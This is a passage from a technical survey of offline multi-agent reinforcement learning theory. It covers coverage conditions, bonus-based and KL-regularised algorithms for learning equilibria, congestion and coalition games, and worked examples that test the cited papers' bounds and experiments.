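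The number of players has thus disappeared from the logarithm but can still enter through C_A, just as it can through C.

### Computing the answer

BCEL must search through all joint strategies on the list and, for each response, find the highest prediction that fits the data. Zhang and colleagues present it as a result about how much data is enough, not as a practical algorithm. Like Cui and Du, they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find correlated or coarse correlated equilibria offline, and they suggest adapting V-learning.

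*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* gives a partial answer for linear Markov games. The data are pairs of recorded plays with each player's preference between them, and an attacker may have altered a fraction of the pairs. The learner estimates rewards with a method that resists the corruption, computes optimistic and pessimistic values, and minimises the estimated gap. This search is intractable for Nash equilibria. For coarse correlated equilibria, the problem in each state becomes one that Optimistic Hedge, a repeated-play method, can solve, and the whole algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. "Optimistic" here refers to a guess about the next round's payoffs, not to a bonus. Under unilateral coverage, the part of the gap due to the attacker grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction.

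Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024) restrict the game instead in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*. They assume that each player's reward is a sum of terms involving only a few players each, and call the largest number of players in a term the interaction rank K. With ten players and ten actions each, pairwise terms (K = 2) reduce each player's reward from one table of ten billion entries to nine tables of 100.

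The structure also makes the learned rewards more reliable when the players depart from the data. If ten players each adopt a strategy that makes any action at most ten times as likely as in the data, the squared error of the learned rewards can grow by a factor of ten billion in general, but by at most about 32,000, up to a constant, if K = 2. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm uses no bonus. Each player repeatedly improves its strategy against the learned rewards while a penalty keeps it close to the data, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of players. The algorithm finds approximate coarse correlated equilibria in one-round games, and in Markov games where each player's own state changes independently of the others.

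### Populations too large to count

In a mean-field game, the population is so large that no single player affects it. Each player's reward and next state depend on the player's own state and action and on how the whole population is distributed over states and actions. If everyone else follows the strategy η, one player who follows π earns J(π; η) on average, and the equilibrium gap is

Gap(η) = max over π of J(π; η) − J(η; η)

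Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, extended the interval method to such games. They assume that rewards and transitions depend on the population only through the averages of a few features of each player's state and action, such as the number of drivers on each road. The algorithm has to learn these features from the data.

The data consist of N episodes. Each contains one player's path and, at every step, the states and actions of K players drawn at random from the population, whose strategy may change between episodes. The learner has a finite list of models, each with its own features, rewards and transitions. It scores each model by how well that model predicts the recorded rewards and next states, using the K sampled players to estimate the population averages, and keeps the models that score nearly as well as the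 best. For every candidate strategy η, it takes the highest J(π; η) that any remaining model gives for any deviation π and subtracts the lowest J(η; η) that any remaining model gives. It returns the strategy with the smallest difference.

The learner fits models of the game because value functions that depend only on the current population averages are not enough. In a two-step example, a player who goes to place u in the first step earns, in the second step, the share of the population that is also there. Two strategies can give the same averages in the first step even though one sends everyone to u and the other sends nobody there. Going to u is then worth 1 under the first strategy and 0 under the second.

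The guarantee has the same form as the one for BCEL. For every strategy η,

Gap(η̂) ≤ Gap(η) + R(η; η) + min over π̃ of [ R(π̃; η) + subopt(π̃) ]

plus any error in the final minimisation. R(π; η) bounds the error in J(π; η), and it equals √((1 + (H − 1)²) s κ). The quantity s measures how well the remaining models fit the logged populations, and it is of order H log(|Θ|/δ)/N + H/K, where |Θ| is the number of models. The coefficient κ measures how much a model's error can grow when the learner moves from the logged populations to the one that η produces. The data need to support one strategy with a small gap and one good response to it, so κ may be large for other deviations.

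Because s contains H/K, the guarantee does not shrink to zero with more episodes if each episode records only a few players. In a one-step game with K = 1,024, √(H/K) is about 0.03, regardless of the number of episodes.

The theorem also assumes that the population can change the probabilities of transitions but not which transitions are possible. It therefore excludes a game in which a crowded road becomes impassable. The coverage such games require is unknown, because Makkar and colleagues did not prove a lower bound.

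### The routing experiment

The full algorithm takes too much computation to run, so Makkar and colleagues tested only whether a neural network can learn useful features of the population. Their one-step game has five origins, five destinations and two layers of four intermediate nodes each. A player's state is an origin and a destination, and an action picks one node from each layer. There are 400 state-action pairs, but the travel time depends only on the traffic on the network's 56 links.

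They trained six reward models that differ in what they receive about the population:

| Model | Information about the population |
|---|---|
| Single-agent | none |
| Raw mean | average of the sampled players' origins, destinations and actions |
| Learned mean field | average of features that the network learns for each sampled player |
| Full distribution | frequencies of all 400 combinations in the sample |
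| Finite-sample oracle | true link loads of the sampled players |
| Infinite-population oracle | true link loads of the whole population |

The raw mean gives the traffic on the 16 middle links but not on the 40 outer ones. N ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 and K from 1 to 1,024, with five training runs for each setting. The researchers searched for an equilibrium of each fitted game and measured its gap under the true rewards. The same search with the true rewards reached a gap of about 0.00001, so nearly all of any larger gap comes from errors in the reward model.

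With the most data, the two oracles did about equally well and had the smallest reward errors and equilibrium gaps. The learned mean field came next, followed by the raw mean and the single-agent model. With K = 1, the learned features had no advantage over the raw mean, since there was only one player to average. The model with the full distribution did worse on average than the learned mean field, although it received all the information and had almost the same number of parameters (37,297 versus 37,209).

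The design favours learned features in two ways. The network outputs 56 numbers, the same as the number of links. Nearly all the models also had their lowest validation error at the last check, after 40,000 training steps, which suggests that they were still improving. Longer training might therefore change the ranking, as Makkar and colleagues acknowledge for the full-distribution model. The equilibrium search treated each fitted reward as correct, with no optimistic or pessimistic values, so the experiment provides no evidence about the interval method itself.

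## Bonuses when the data record only part of the outcome, 2022 to 2026

Learned features let a learner use records of one joint action to predict the outcome of another. In some games, simple counts are enough because many joint actions share the same parts. Using counts this way requires a new bonus and data that show the value of each part.

### Counting users instead of joint actions

In a congestion game, each of m players picks a set of facilities, such as roads, from F shared ones. A facility gives everyone who uses it the same reward, between −1 and 1, which depends only on its load, the number of players using it. A player's total reward is the sum of the rewards from the chosen facilities. Such a game always has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

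With F facilities, a player can have up to 2^F actions. The unilateral coefficient C is at least the largest action count of any player, so the general bounds grow exponentially with the number of facilities. Five players and ten facilities give up to about 10¹⁵ joint actions, but only 50 combinations of a facility and a load from 1 to 5.

Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, exploited this structure with an optimistic algorithm that learns by playing. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Offline congestion games*, adapted its bonus to fixed data. Suppose each record contains the reward of every facility in use. The learner averages the rewards of facility f over the N_f(n) records in which exactly n players used it. Player i's bonus for joint action a is

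b_i(a) = Σ over f in a_i of √( ι / max(N_f(n_f(a)), 1) ), with ι = 2 log(4(m + 1)F/δ)

where a_i is the player's set of facilities and n_f(a) is the load on f. The algorithm then minimises the surrogate gap, taking the largest of the players' terms instead of their sum. As in Cui and Du's proof, any bonus that covers the estimation error will do. Gap_max is then at most twice the sum of a player's average bonus at the equilibrium and the same player's largest average bonus after deviating alone, for whichever player has the largest sum. Extending the method to a new kind of game therefore only requires a new bonus.

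Suppose a game with five players and ten facilities has a pure equilibrium, δ is 0.05, total rewards range from −10 to 10, and the target gap is at most 1. If every relevant combination of facility and load has N records, the gap is at most 4F√(ι/N), which meets the target when N is about 27,000. One player's deviation changes a facility's load by at most one, so three loads per facility matter. Each record provides information on all ten facilities, so about 81,000 records are enough if they cover these loads evenly.

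A learner who counts joint actions has to cover the equilibrium and 1,023 deviations for each of the five players. By the same calculation with Hoeffding's bonus, that requires about 200 million records. The closed-form bound of Jiang and colleagues, 8√(m + 1) C_fac ιF/√N_total, is much looser than the direct calculation and requires about 100 million. C_fac is the unilateral coefficient computed for facility loads, and it is at most 3 for the best possible dataset.

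### The one-unit deviation condition

For at least one equilibrium, the data must contain every facility at every load that the equilibrium or a unilateral deviation from it produces. Jiang and colleagues call this one-unit deviation coverage. The data need not contain the deviations, because other joint actions can produce the same loads.

An example with a single facility, which five players may each use or ignore, shows that no weaker condition is enough in general. Players who ignore the facility get nothing, and the table gives each user's reward.

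| Number of users | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Game 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The data contain only loads 1, 3 and 4, so every recorded reward is 1 in both games. The pure equilibria have one or five users in Game 1 and four users in Game 2. For each game, the data lack one load that matters for checking an equilibrium.

Jiang and colleagues state that any answer has a gap of at least 1/2 in one of the two games. This bound is too high for mixed strategies. If each player uses the facility with probability 0.87, the gap is about 0.13 in both games. The conclusion still holds with a smaller constant, because no strategy is an equilibrium of both games.

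### When the records contain only totals

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. A navigation company that knows the travel time on every road has facility-level feedback. A company that advertises its products on several websites may know only the sales of each product, which is agent-level feedback. A competitor may know only total sales, which is game-level feedback.

Suppose two players may each use either of two facilities, both or neither:

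| | Facility 1, one user | Facility 1, two users | Facility 2, one user | Facility 2, two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Game 4 | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

In every record, either both players use both facilities or one player uses both and the other uses neither. The data cover every load. But with agent-level feedback, the learner sees the same rewards in Game 3 and Game 4, which are −0.5 per player in the first case and 2 for the only user in the second. Both players should use facility 1 in Game 3, while only one should in Game 4. The learner can't tell which game is being played, even though one-unit deviation coverage holds.

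The solution treats the rewards as mF unknown numbers, one for each facility and load, and fits them by regression. The bonus has the form that Zhong and colleagues used for linear games. Here the feature vector φ_i(a) has a 1 for each combination of facility and load that contributes to player i's reward, and every player's features in every record count as data. The multiplier is √β, where β is of order mF up to logarithms. The coverage condition requires that, for some equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it, the n records are at least as informative in every direction as C_agent × n plays of that deviation. Unlike with C, a larger C_agent is better. The gap is then at most 4√(mFβ/(C_agent n)).

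If players may choose any set of facilities, the data need only include each player adding or dropping one facility at a time while everything else stays at the equilibrium. The effect of a larger deviation is the sum of the effects of these single changes. For five players and ten facilities, this takes 50 joint actions, instead of the more than 5,000 needed to include every deviation by a single player.

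Game-level feedback can omit even more information. Suppose one player uses both facilities and the other uses only facility 1. With agent-level feedback, the second player's reward is the value of facility 1 at load 2, and subtracting it from the first player's reward gives the value of facility 2 at load 1. With game-level feedback, the data contain only the total reward, which is twice the facility 1 value plus the facility 2 value. This total is 0 in a game where the values are 0.5 and −1, and also in one where they are −0.5 and 1.

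The learner can again use regression, this time on the total reward. A suitable dataset contains the equilibrium and, for each facility, joint actions that change only that facility's load, to one more user, one fewer, and none. Ten facilities then need only about 31 joint actions. Coarser feedback therefore does not always require more kinds of records, but the records must be chosen to separate the unknown values.

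These results concern the amount of data needed, and the algorithm still has to search over all joint strategies. Jiang and colleagues ran no experiments. A later test on congestion games gives little sign that intervals improve play. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) compared ways to select how many players' joint effects a reward model should include, using 512 small games in which three players each choose one of two resources. Selectors that used single estimates had the lowest average regret. The interval methods provided certificates and could decline to choose.

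### Teams that overlap

*Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) applied the same algorithm to coalition formation. Its motivating example is a consulting firm that uses past evaluations to assign consultants to project teams. Each of n agents joins one or more of k possible teams. Two agents in the same team get the same utility from each other, between −1 and 1, which may differ between teams. An agent's total utility is the sum of these values over all fellow members in all its teams. A pure equilibrium always exists, because any deviation by one agent changes half the sum of all agents' utilities by exactly what that agent gains.

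With ten agents and five teams, each agent can have 31 actions, which gives about 8 × 10¹⁴ joint actions. There are only 45 pairs of agents and so 225 combinations of a pair and a team. If the records show how much each agent benefited from each team member (semi-bandit feedback), the bonus is

b_i(a) = Σ over agent i's teams ℓ and fellow members j of √( 2 log(4(n + 1)k/δ) / max(N_ij,ℓ, 1) )

where N_ij,ℓ is the number of records in which i and j were both in team ℓ. The gap is again at most twice the expected bonuses at the equilibrium and its deviations, plus an error ε_opt from the search. That error is hard to avoid because finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete even when all utilities are known, which makes it as hard as any problem in a broad class of local-search problems.

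Cohen's coverage condition requires that if an equilibrium or a unilateral deviation from it gives team ℓ a certain size, the data contain that team at that size. Cohen uses this condition to derive a bound on the gap of order kn^3.5 c_size/√M, up to logarithms, where M is the number of records and c_size measures how well the data cover the team sizes.

Covering every required team size isn't enough, because data on one pair of agents don't reveal another pair's utility. Suppose four agents each join one of two teams, and only agents 1 and 2 care about each other. In the data, these two are always on different teams, while agents 3 and 4 choose at random. Both teams appear at sizes 1, 2 and 3, as the condition requires, but the learner cannot tell whether agents 1 and 2 would each get 1 or −1 from being together. Any pure strategy profile it outputs therefore has a gap of 1 in one of the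 two cases, however large the dataset, which contradicts Cohen's bound for pure strategies. The proof wrongly drops pairs that never met from the bonus, although their utility may be anything from −1 to 1.

The learner therefore needs records of every pair that could meet in a team at the equilibrium or after a unilateral deviation. If the data meet this condition, the bonus above works, and the number of counts still doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents.

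The proof that size coverage is necessary uses games in which a pair's utility depends on the size of the team. The estimator cannot represent such games because it keeps only one average for each pair and team. A learner could keep separate counts for every pair, team and size, about 2,000 counts for ten agents and five teams.

Cohen gives two three-agent games for the case where the records show only each agent's total utility (bandit feedback). The data cover every required size, but any answer has a gap of at least 1/20 in one of the games. The remedy, as in congestion games, is to fit the n²k unknown utilities by regression and use the matching bonus. If the M records are at least as informative as c_act × M plays of every unilateral deviation, the gap is at most 4√(n²kβ/(c_act M)) + ε_opt.

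### What the coalition experiments measure

Cohen tested the algorithm on randomly generated games with 5 to 25 agents and 5 to 25 teams, using datasets of 100 to 30,000 records and averaging over five runs. In some datasets all agents chose their teams at random, while in the others only agent 1 did and everyone else always made the same choice. The algorithm searched for a good strategy by repeatedly moving each agent's strategy towards its optimistic best response, and stopped when the improvement fell below 0.001.

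The closed-form bound is far too loose to predict the results. With ten agents, five teams, 30,000 records and c_size = 3, the bound on the gap is more than 20,000, but no agent could gain more than 90.

In the experiments, the surrogate gap fell quickly and then more slowly as the random datasets grew, and it remained high when only agent 1 varied its choices. Cohen takes these results as support for the coverage condition. But the surrogate gap includes the bonuses. These shrink with more data even if the strategy stays the same, and they remain large for pairs that never meet even if the strategy is an equilibrium. The experimental results don't include the true gap, which a simulation with known utilities could estimate.

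In the main experiments, a pair's utility was also proportional to the size of its team, so an average over all sizes can be wrong for every size. The surrogate gap may then not be an upper bound on the true gap. Variants without this dependence on team size showed similar trends. Separately, one version draws utilities uniformly between −1 and 1 after the agents have chosen their teams. If it draws new values for every record, all the average utilities are zero and every strategy is an equilibrium.

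No experiment compares the optimistic bonus on deviations with a smaller bonus or none, so the results don't show whether optimism led to better strategies.

### Learning from preferences alone

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies data without reward values. Each record contains two complete plays of a Markov game and each player's preference between them. If a player's total rewards in the two plays are R and R′, the player prefers the first with probability e^R/(e^R + e^R′), which is 73% for totals of 3 and 2.

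Rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The learner's uncertainty about a strategy is the sum of a transition part, which depends on the features in the recorded plays, and a reward part, which depends on the differences between the features of the two plays in each comparison. Unilateral coverage means that this uncertainty is small for an equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is enough to learn an approximate equilibrium with a variant of Cui and Du's surrogate minimisation. Data on the equilibrium alone are not enough. If they were, a learner could convert ordinary reward data into comparisons and solve problems already known to be unsolvable.

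Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same amount to every reward at some step would change neither the preferences nor the equilibrium gap, but the definition of uncertainty still counts this unknown amount. In a one-round game with four joint actions, each with its own feature, and a regularisation constant of 1, the feature difference for each comparison has 1 for one joint action and −1 for another. No comparison therefore provides information about the common level of the rewards, and the reward part of the uncertainty is at least 0.5 for each joint action, however many comparisons there are.

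If a surrogate gap uses separate bonuses for the values of deviating and staying, it counts uncertainty about their common level twice, even though that level cancels in the true gap. A single bonus for the difference between the two values would avoid this.

### Datasets with and without deviations

The algorithm in the theorem is too slow to run, so Zhang and colleagues tested a different one. It trains a neural network to predict rewards from simulated preferences and trains a second model to imitate the players in the data. It then looks for strategies that maximise the predicted rewards of all players plus β log π_b(s, a), where π_b(s, a) is the second model's probability of joint action a in state s. This term penalises joint actions that are rare in the data.

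The experiments used four datasets built from expert play, random play, less-trained "rookie" play and unilateral play, in which one rookie replaces one expert. The Diversified dataset contained equal shares of all four kinds of play. Mix-Unilateral was half expert, a quarter unilateral and a quarter random. Mix-Expert was three quarters expert and one quarter random, and Pure-Expert was all expert. The table gives average scores with the main method, where higher is better.

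| Task | Diversified | Mix-Unilateral | Mix-Expert | Pure-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −21.2 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Reference | −18.9 | −18.8 | −18.8 | −29.0 |
| Overcooked | 238.9 | 221.8 | 35.3 | 3.4 |

In Spread, the agents try to cover several landmarks; in Reference, each must direct the other to a target; and in Overcooked, two cooks work together in a kitchen. In a fourth task, Tag, a group chases a prey whose strategy the researchers kept fixed. The share of expert play mattered more than variety in Tag.

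Unilateral plays made a large difference only in Overcooked. In Reference, adding random plays was enough. Both results may have more to do with learning rewards than with checking for deviations. Two expert plays are often about equally good, so comparing them reveals little about what makes a play good. Comparing an expert play with a worse one reveals more.

The experiments also measure the agents' scores instead of how much one agent could gain by deviating. A high team score doesn't show that the strategies are near an equilibrium, especially if the players' interests differ. The results do support pessimism about unfamiliar joint actions. In Overcooked, the average score was 0 without the penalty (β = 0), 150 with β = 1 and 239 with β = 10. None of the algorithms compared was optimistic about deviations.

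### Self-play with a fixed dataset

Fictitious self-play is a standard way to train agents for zero-sum games. Each player repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies, which normally requires new games against each new opponent. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents OFF-FSP, which replaces these games with reweighted records.

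If the opponent in a rock-paper-scissors dataset played rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, the learner can imitate an opponent who plays each a third of the time by giving records with rock a weight of 0.56 and the others a weight of 1.67. In games with several moves, the weight is the probability that the new opponent would have made the recorded moves divided by the probability that the original opponent made them. OFF-FSP then uses an existing offline method for one decision-maker to learn a best response from the weighted records, adds it to the average strategy and repeats.

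By default, OFF-FSP computes best responses with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. Chen and colleagues cite Cui and Du's theory but use no counts or confidence intervals. Unlike the surrogate gap, OFF-FSP is also pessimistic about deviations, so a player may never learn to defend against an opponent's profitable deviation if it is rare in the data. The method produces no certificate that would reveal this weakness.

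This pessimism helps on a second rock-paper-scissors dataset, where player 2 has an extra action, Rock2, with the same payoffs as rock. The data contain Rock2 only against scissors, where it always wins. Without a penalty for unfamiliar actions, player 2 learns to always choose Rock2 and loses to paper. OFF-FSP with CQL avoids Rock2 and comes close to an equilibrium.

Minimising the surrogate gap would work badly here. Because Rock2 might beat everything, every strategy of player 1 has the same worst possible payoff, so the algorithm does not favour an even mixture over always playing rock. CQL does better because Rock2 does not in fact beat everything. If it did, CQL would miss a profitable deviation, and the large surrogate gap would be a justified warning.

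Chen and colleagues also tested OFF-FSP on two small poker games and the board game Oshi Zumo. Each dataset had 10,000 plays, either from a mixture of expert and random strategies or from strategies at different stages of training. OFF-FSP had the smallest true equilibrium gap, summed over both players, in most cases, and was about as good as imitation learning when the data came only from experts. It also beat an earlier method that first learns a model of the game, although the main comparison left out that method's step of mixing its result with imitation. In Leduc poker, replacing CQL with ordinary Q-learning, which has no penalty for rare actions, left a large gap, while two other cautious methods did about as well as CQL. The test therefore compares pessimism with no adjustment, but not with an optimistic estimate of deviations.

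The last experiment was a physical game in which a person throws a ball at one of three baskets and a robot arm tries to block it. The training data were 50 plays with an expert controlling the robot and 150 with the robot moving at random. Ten people then threw 20 balls at each basket against each method.

| Method | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 55% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
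| Imitation of successful plays | 45% | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| CQL alone | 40% | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| OFF-FSP with CQL | 80% | 75% | 90% | 82% |

OFF-FSP blocked 49 of 60 throws and CQL alone blocked 41, so the overall difference could be partly chance. The difference is clearer at basket 1, where they blocked 16 and 8 throws respectively. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to training against a more balanced opponent than the one in the data. However, CQL alone did worst at basket 1, which received 29% of the recorded throws, and best at basket 2, which received 11%. The throwers were not trained to exploit the robot's weaknesses, so the block rates don't show how much a best-responding opponent could gain.

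## Equilibrium learning without bonuses, 2024 to 2026

In April and May 2026, four papers gave guarantees for offline algorithms that neither add nor subtract a bonus. These algorithms fit the payoffs to the data and solve the estimated game as if it were the true one. For one decision-maker, this is the greedy rule, which can pick a bad option because of a single lucky record. The guarantees are possible because the papers change the game so that each player is penalized for departing from a fixed reference strategy.

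### A penalty for leaving the reference

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a strategy π is from the reference π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

It is zero if the two strategies are the same and infinite if π uses an action that the reference never plays. In a one-round zero-sum game with payoff V(μ, ν), the penalised payoff is

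J(μ, ν) = V(μ, ν) − KL(μ ‖ π_ref)/η + KL(ν ‖ π_ref)/η

Player 1 maximises J and player 2 minimises it, so each is penalised for their own departures from the reference. A small η makes the penalty large and keeps both players near the reference, while a large η makes it negligible. The penalised game always has exactly one equilibrium, even if the original game has several.

Player 1's best response to ν plays each action a with probability proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(η V(a, ν)). If two actions earn 0.7 and 0.3 on average and π_ref plays each half the time, the best response plays the better action 60% of the time when η = 1 and 88% when η = 5.

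Games of this kind represent the training of language models on human preferences. Two models answer the same prompt, the payoff is the probability that a reader prefers the first model's answer, and the penalty keeps each model close to its starting point.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, studied how to learn such a game from a fixed set of comparisons, and they used pessimism. Their algorithm keeps every preference function whose predictions on the recorded comparisons are close to those of the best-fitting one, much as BCEL keeps value predictions that fit the data. It scores each strategy by the lowest penalised payoff that any of these functions and any opponent allow, and returns the strategy with the highest score. With high probability, the strategy's guaranteed payoff falls short of the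 equilibrium value by at most

4 √( 2C log(|P|/δ) / n )

where |P| is the number of candidate preference functions, n is the number of comparisons, and C measures how well the data cover the equilibrium strategy against every opponent. The two players have symmetric roles, so the same strategy also serves for player 2. The bound does not depend on η, and its 1/√n rate is the usual one for games without a penalty.

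### Solving the estimated game

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) dropped the conservative estimates in *Beyond Pessimism*. Their algorithm takes a class G of payoff functions with values between −1 and 1 and picks the one that best fits the recorded payoffs by least squares. It then returns the equilibrium (μ̂, ν̂) of the penalised game with these estimated payoffs.

Let (μ*, ν*) be the equilibrium of the true penalised game. The gap has two halves, one for each player's output strategy. The half for ν̂ is the amount by which player 1 could beat the equilibrium value when player 2 uses ν̂. If μ† is player 1's best response to ν̂ under the true payoffs, this half equals

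[ J(μ†, ν̂) − J(μ*, ν̂) ] + [ J(μ*, ν̂) − J(μ*, ν*) ]

The proof first rewrites both brackets as KL divergences. In a penalised game, the loss from playing another strategy instead of the best response is exactly the KL divergence between the two, divided by η. The first bracket is therefore KL(μ* ‖ μ†)/η. The second is KL(ν̂ ‖ ν*)/η, because ν* is player 2's best response to μ*. In the example with payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3 and η = 1, a player who stays at the reference earns 0.50 and the best response earns 0.52 after the penalty. The loss is only 0.02, although the two strategies differ by ten percentage points. Without a penalty, a player's payoff is linear in the probabilities, so moving probability to a worse action lowers the payoff in proportion to the amount moved. The penalty makes the payoff curved, so small mistakes near the maximum lower it very little.

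The next step bounds these divergences. If two strategies are proportional to π_ref(a) exp(η q(a)) and π_ref(a) exp(η q′(a)), the KL divergence between them is at most η²/2 times the square of the largest difference between q and q′. For the first bracket, q and q′ are player 1's payoffs against ν* and ν̂. Payoffs are at most 1 in absolute value, so q and q′ differ by at most ‖ν̂ − ν*‖, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The first bracket is therefore at most (η/2)‖ν̂ − ν*‖².

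The second bracket compares ν̂, which responds to μ̂ under the estimated payoffs, with ν*, which responds to μ* under the true ones. It therefore depends on the distance between μ̂ and μ* and on E, the largest error in the estimated payoff of any single action against the other player's equilibrium strategy. Zhang and colleagues bound the bracket by 2η‖μ̂ − μ*‖² + 2ηE².

The last step shows that the equilibrium is stable, in the sense that small payoff errors move it only a little:

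‖μ̂ − μ*‖ + ‖ν̂ − ν*‖ ≤ 2ηE

E involves only unilateral deviations from the equilibrium, although the estimates may also be wrong in cells that play reaches only when both players deviate. An estimate that is too high in such a cell draws player 1 towards it and drives player 2 away from it. When the proof adds up the two players' equilibrium conditions, these errors appear once with each sign and cancel. Substituting the stability bound into the two earlier ones gives

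half of the gap ≤ (5η/2)(2ηE)² + 2ηE² = (2η + 10η³) E²

The other half has the same bound, so the whole gap is at most twice this.

Least squares has an average squared error of order log(|G|/δ)/n on the data. Under unilateral coverage, the squared error along any deviation from (μ*, ν*) is at most C_uni times this, where C_uni is a coverage coefficient for the class G. So E² is of order C_uni log(|G|/δ)/n, and the gap shrinks like 1/n. The proofs for bonus methods bound the gap using the unsquared estimation error, which shrinks only like 1/√n.

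Zhang and colleagues also replaced the exact solution of the estimated game with self-play. Both players start at the reference. In every iteration, each player moves towards actions that do well against the opponent's current strategy under the estimated payoffs, and is also pulled back towards the reference. After T iterations, the last pair of strategies adds at most 24η/√(T + 1) to the gap. With η = 1, reducing this bound to 0.01 takes nearly six million iterations, but these iterations use no new data.

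### More than two players

In May 2026, *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* extended the 1/n rate to one-round games with m players and general payoffs. Its first algorithm, GANE (General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium), estimates each player's payoffs by least squares and returns a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game with a penalty added.

The proof does not use the zero-sum property. Suppose the estimates are 0.03 too high on average under the learned strategies, so that a player's estimated value of keeping the learned strategy is 0.03 too high. Keeping it is the best response in the estimated game, so to a first approximation the estimated value of the best deviation is also 0.03 too high, and the two errors cancel in the difference between the values. The remaining error is at most η/2 times a squared estimation error. The surrogate gap, by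 contrast, allows for both errors in full.

GANE's coverage condition concerns deviations from the reference instead of the unknown equilibrium. C_ref is the largest ratio between the probability of an outcome when one player deviates from the reference and its probability in the data. If the players in the data followed the reference, C_ref is one divided by the smallest probability that the reference gives to any action. It is then 10 if every player chooses evenly among ten actions, regardless of the number of players.

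The bound on the gap, summed over players, is of order

m η C_ref e^(ηm) log(|Q|/δ) / n

where |Q| is the size of each class of payoff functions. The exponential arises because a player at the learned equilibrium may use an action up to e^η times as often as the reference does, and these factors multiply over the players. With five players, e^(ηm) is about 150 if η = 1 and 72 billion if η = 5. When the penalty is strong, the equilibrium lies near the reference, so records of deviations from the reference are informative about it. They can be nearly useless when the penalty is weak.

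GANE also assumes a way to compute the equilibrium of the estimated game. No fast method is likely to exist when the penalty is weak, since the penalised game is then almost the original one. A second algorithm, GAMD (General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent), finds a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. The players update their strategies against each other for T iterations, and a shared signal then selects one iteration at random for everyone to follow. Because the resulting play is correlated, the two errors in the previous argument are averages over different distributions and no longer cancel. The statistical error returns to 1/√n, and stopping after T iterations adds an error of about 1/T.

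In *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, Chen and Zhang (2026) looked for a Nash equilibrium that players can reach by updating separately. In an α-potential game, when one player deviates, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as a single function shared by all players, up to an error of α. Congestion games have α = 0, and every finite game fits the definition for some α.

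The first algorithm, ROPE, takes the same two steps as GANE, relies on the same coverage of deviations from the reference, and has nearly the same bound, which does not depend on α. The second algorithm, OPMD, relies on the potential function. Each player improves their own penalised payoff, and together these updates roughly increase the potential. For m players and T iterations, OPMD's bound adds mα and an optimisation error of order m^1.5/√T to the statistical error. With ten players and α = 0.05, mα alone is 0.5. For a fixed number of players, matching the 1/n rate takes on the order of n² iterations, or about 100 million for 10,000 records.

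### More than one step

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, applied the approach to games with states. Their algorithm ROSE works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next state by least squares, solves the penalised game in every state, and passes the resulting values, penalties included, to the step before. SOS-MD replaces the exact solution with self-play and returns the last iterate. For H steps and under unilateral coverage, their bound on the gap of ROSE is of order

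(ηH⁵ + η³H⁹) C_uni log(|Q|/δ) / n

The theorem also has a condition on η, which rearranges to

η + log(1/p) ≤ 1/(4H²)

where p is the smallest positive probability in the reference. The right-hand side is at most 0.25. If the reference mixes two or more actions anywhere, p is at most 1/2 and log(1/p) is at least 0.69, so no η satisfies the condition. The theorem then covers only references that always play one action in each state. A player cannot leave such a reference without an infinite penalty, so there is nothing to learn. Chen and colleagues do not point this out; it follows from rearranging their condition. The guarantee for SOS-MD has the same condition.

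The one-round theorem of Zhang and colleagues has no such restriction. This theorem does not establish a 1/n rate for games with several steps, though one may well hold.

### How much the faster rate is worth

Chen and colleagues list their 1/n rate beside the 1/√n rates of PNVI, PMVI and BCEL. Those methods bound the ordinary equilibrium gap, while the new bounds apply to the gap of the penalised game. The fairest comparison is with Ye and colleagues, who measure the same penalised gap. The table shows how many records each bound requires for a preference game with 1,000 candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and a coverage coefficient of 10, calculated with the constants in the two proofs.

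| Penalised gap | Pessimism, any η | No bonus, η = 1 | No bonus, η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 million | 1.1 million | 110 million |
| 0.01 | 130 million | 11 million | 1.1 billion |
| 0.001 | 13 billion | 110 million | 11 billion |

With a strong penalty, the bound without a bonus is better at every accuracy in the table, but with η = 5 it is better only when the target accuracy is about 0.001. These are upper bounds on the number of records, so either algorithm may need fewer in practice.

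If the penalty is part of the goal, as when a developer wants a language model to stay near its starting point, a small penalised gap is the right target. Otherwise, the penalised equilibrium only approximates an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose player 1 earns 0.6 from one action and 0.4 from the other, whatever player 2 does, and the reference plays each half the time. With η = 1 and unlimited data, the algorithm finds the exact penalised equilibrium, but player 1 still chooses the worse action 45% of the time and could gain 0.09 by always choosing the better one.

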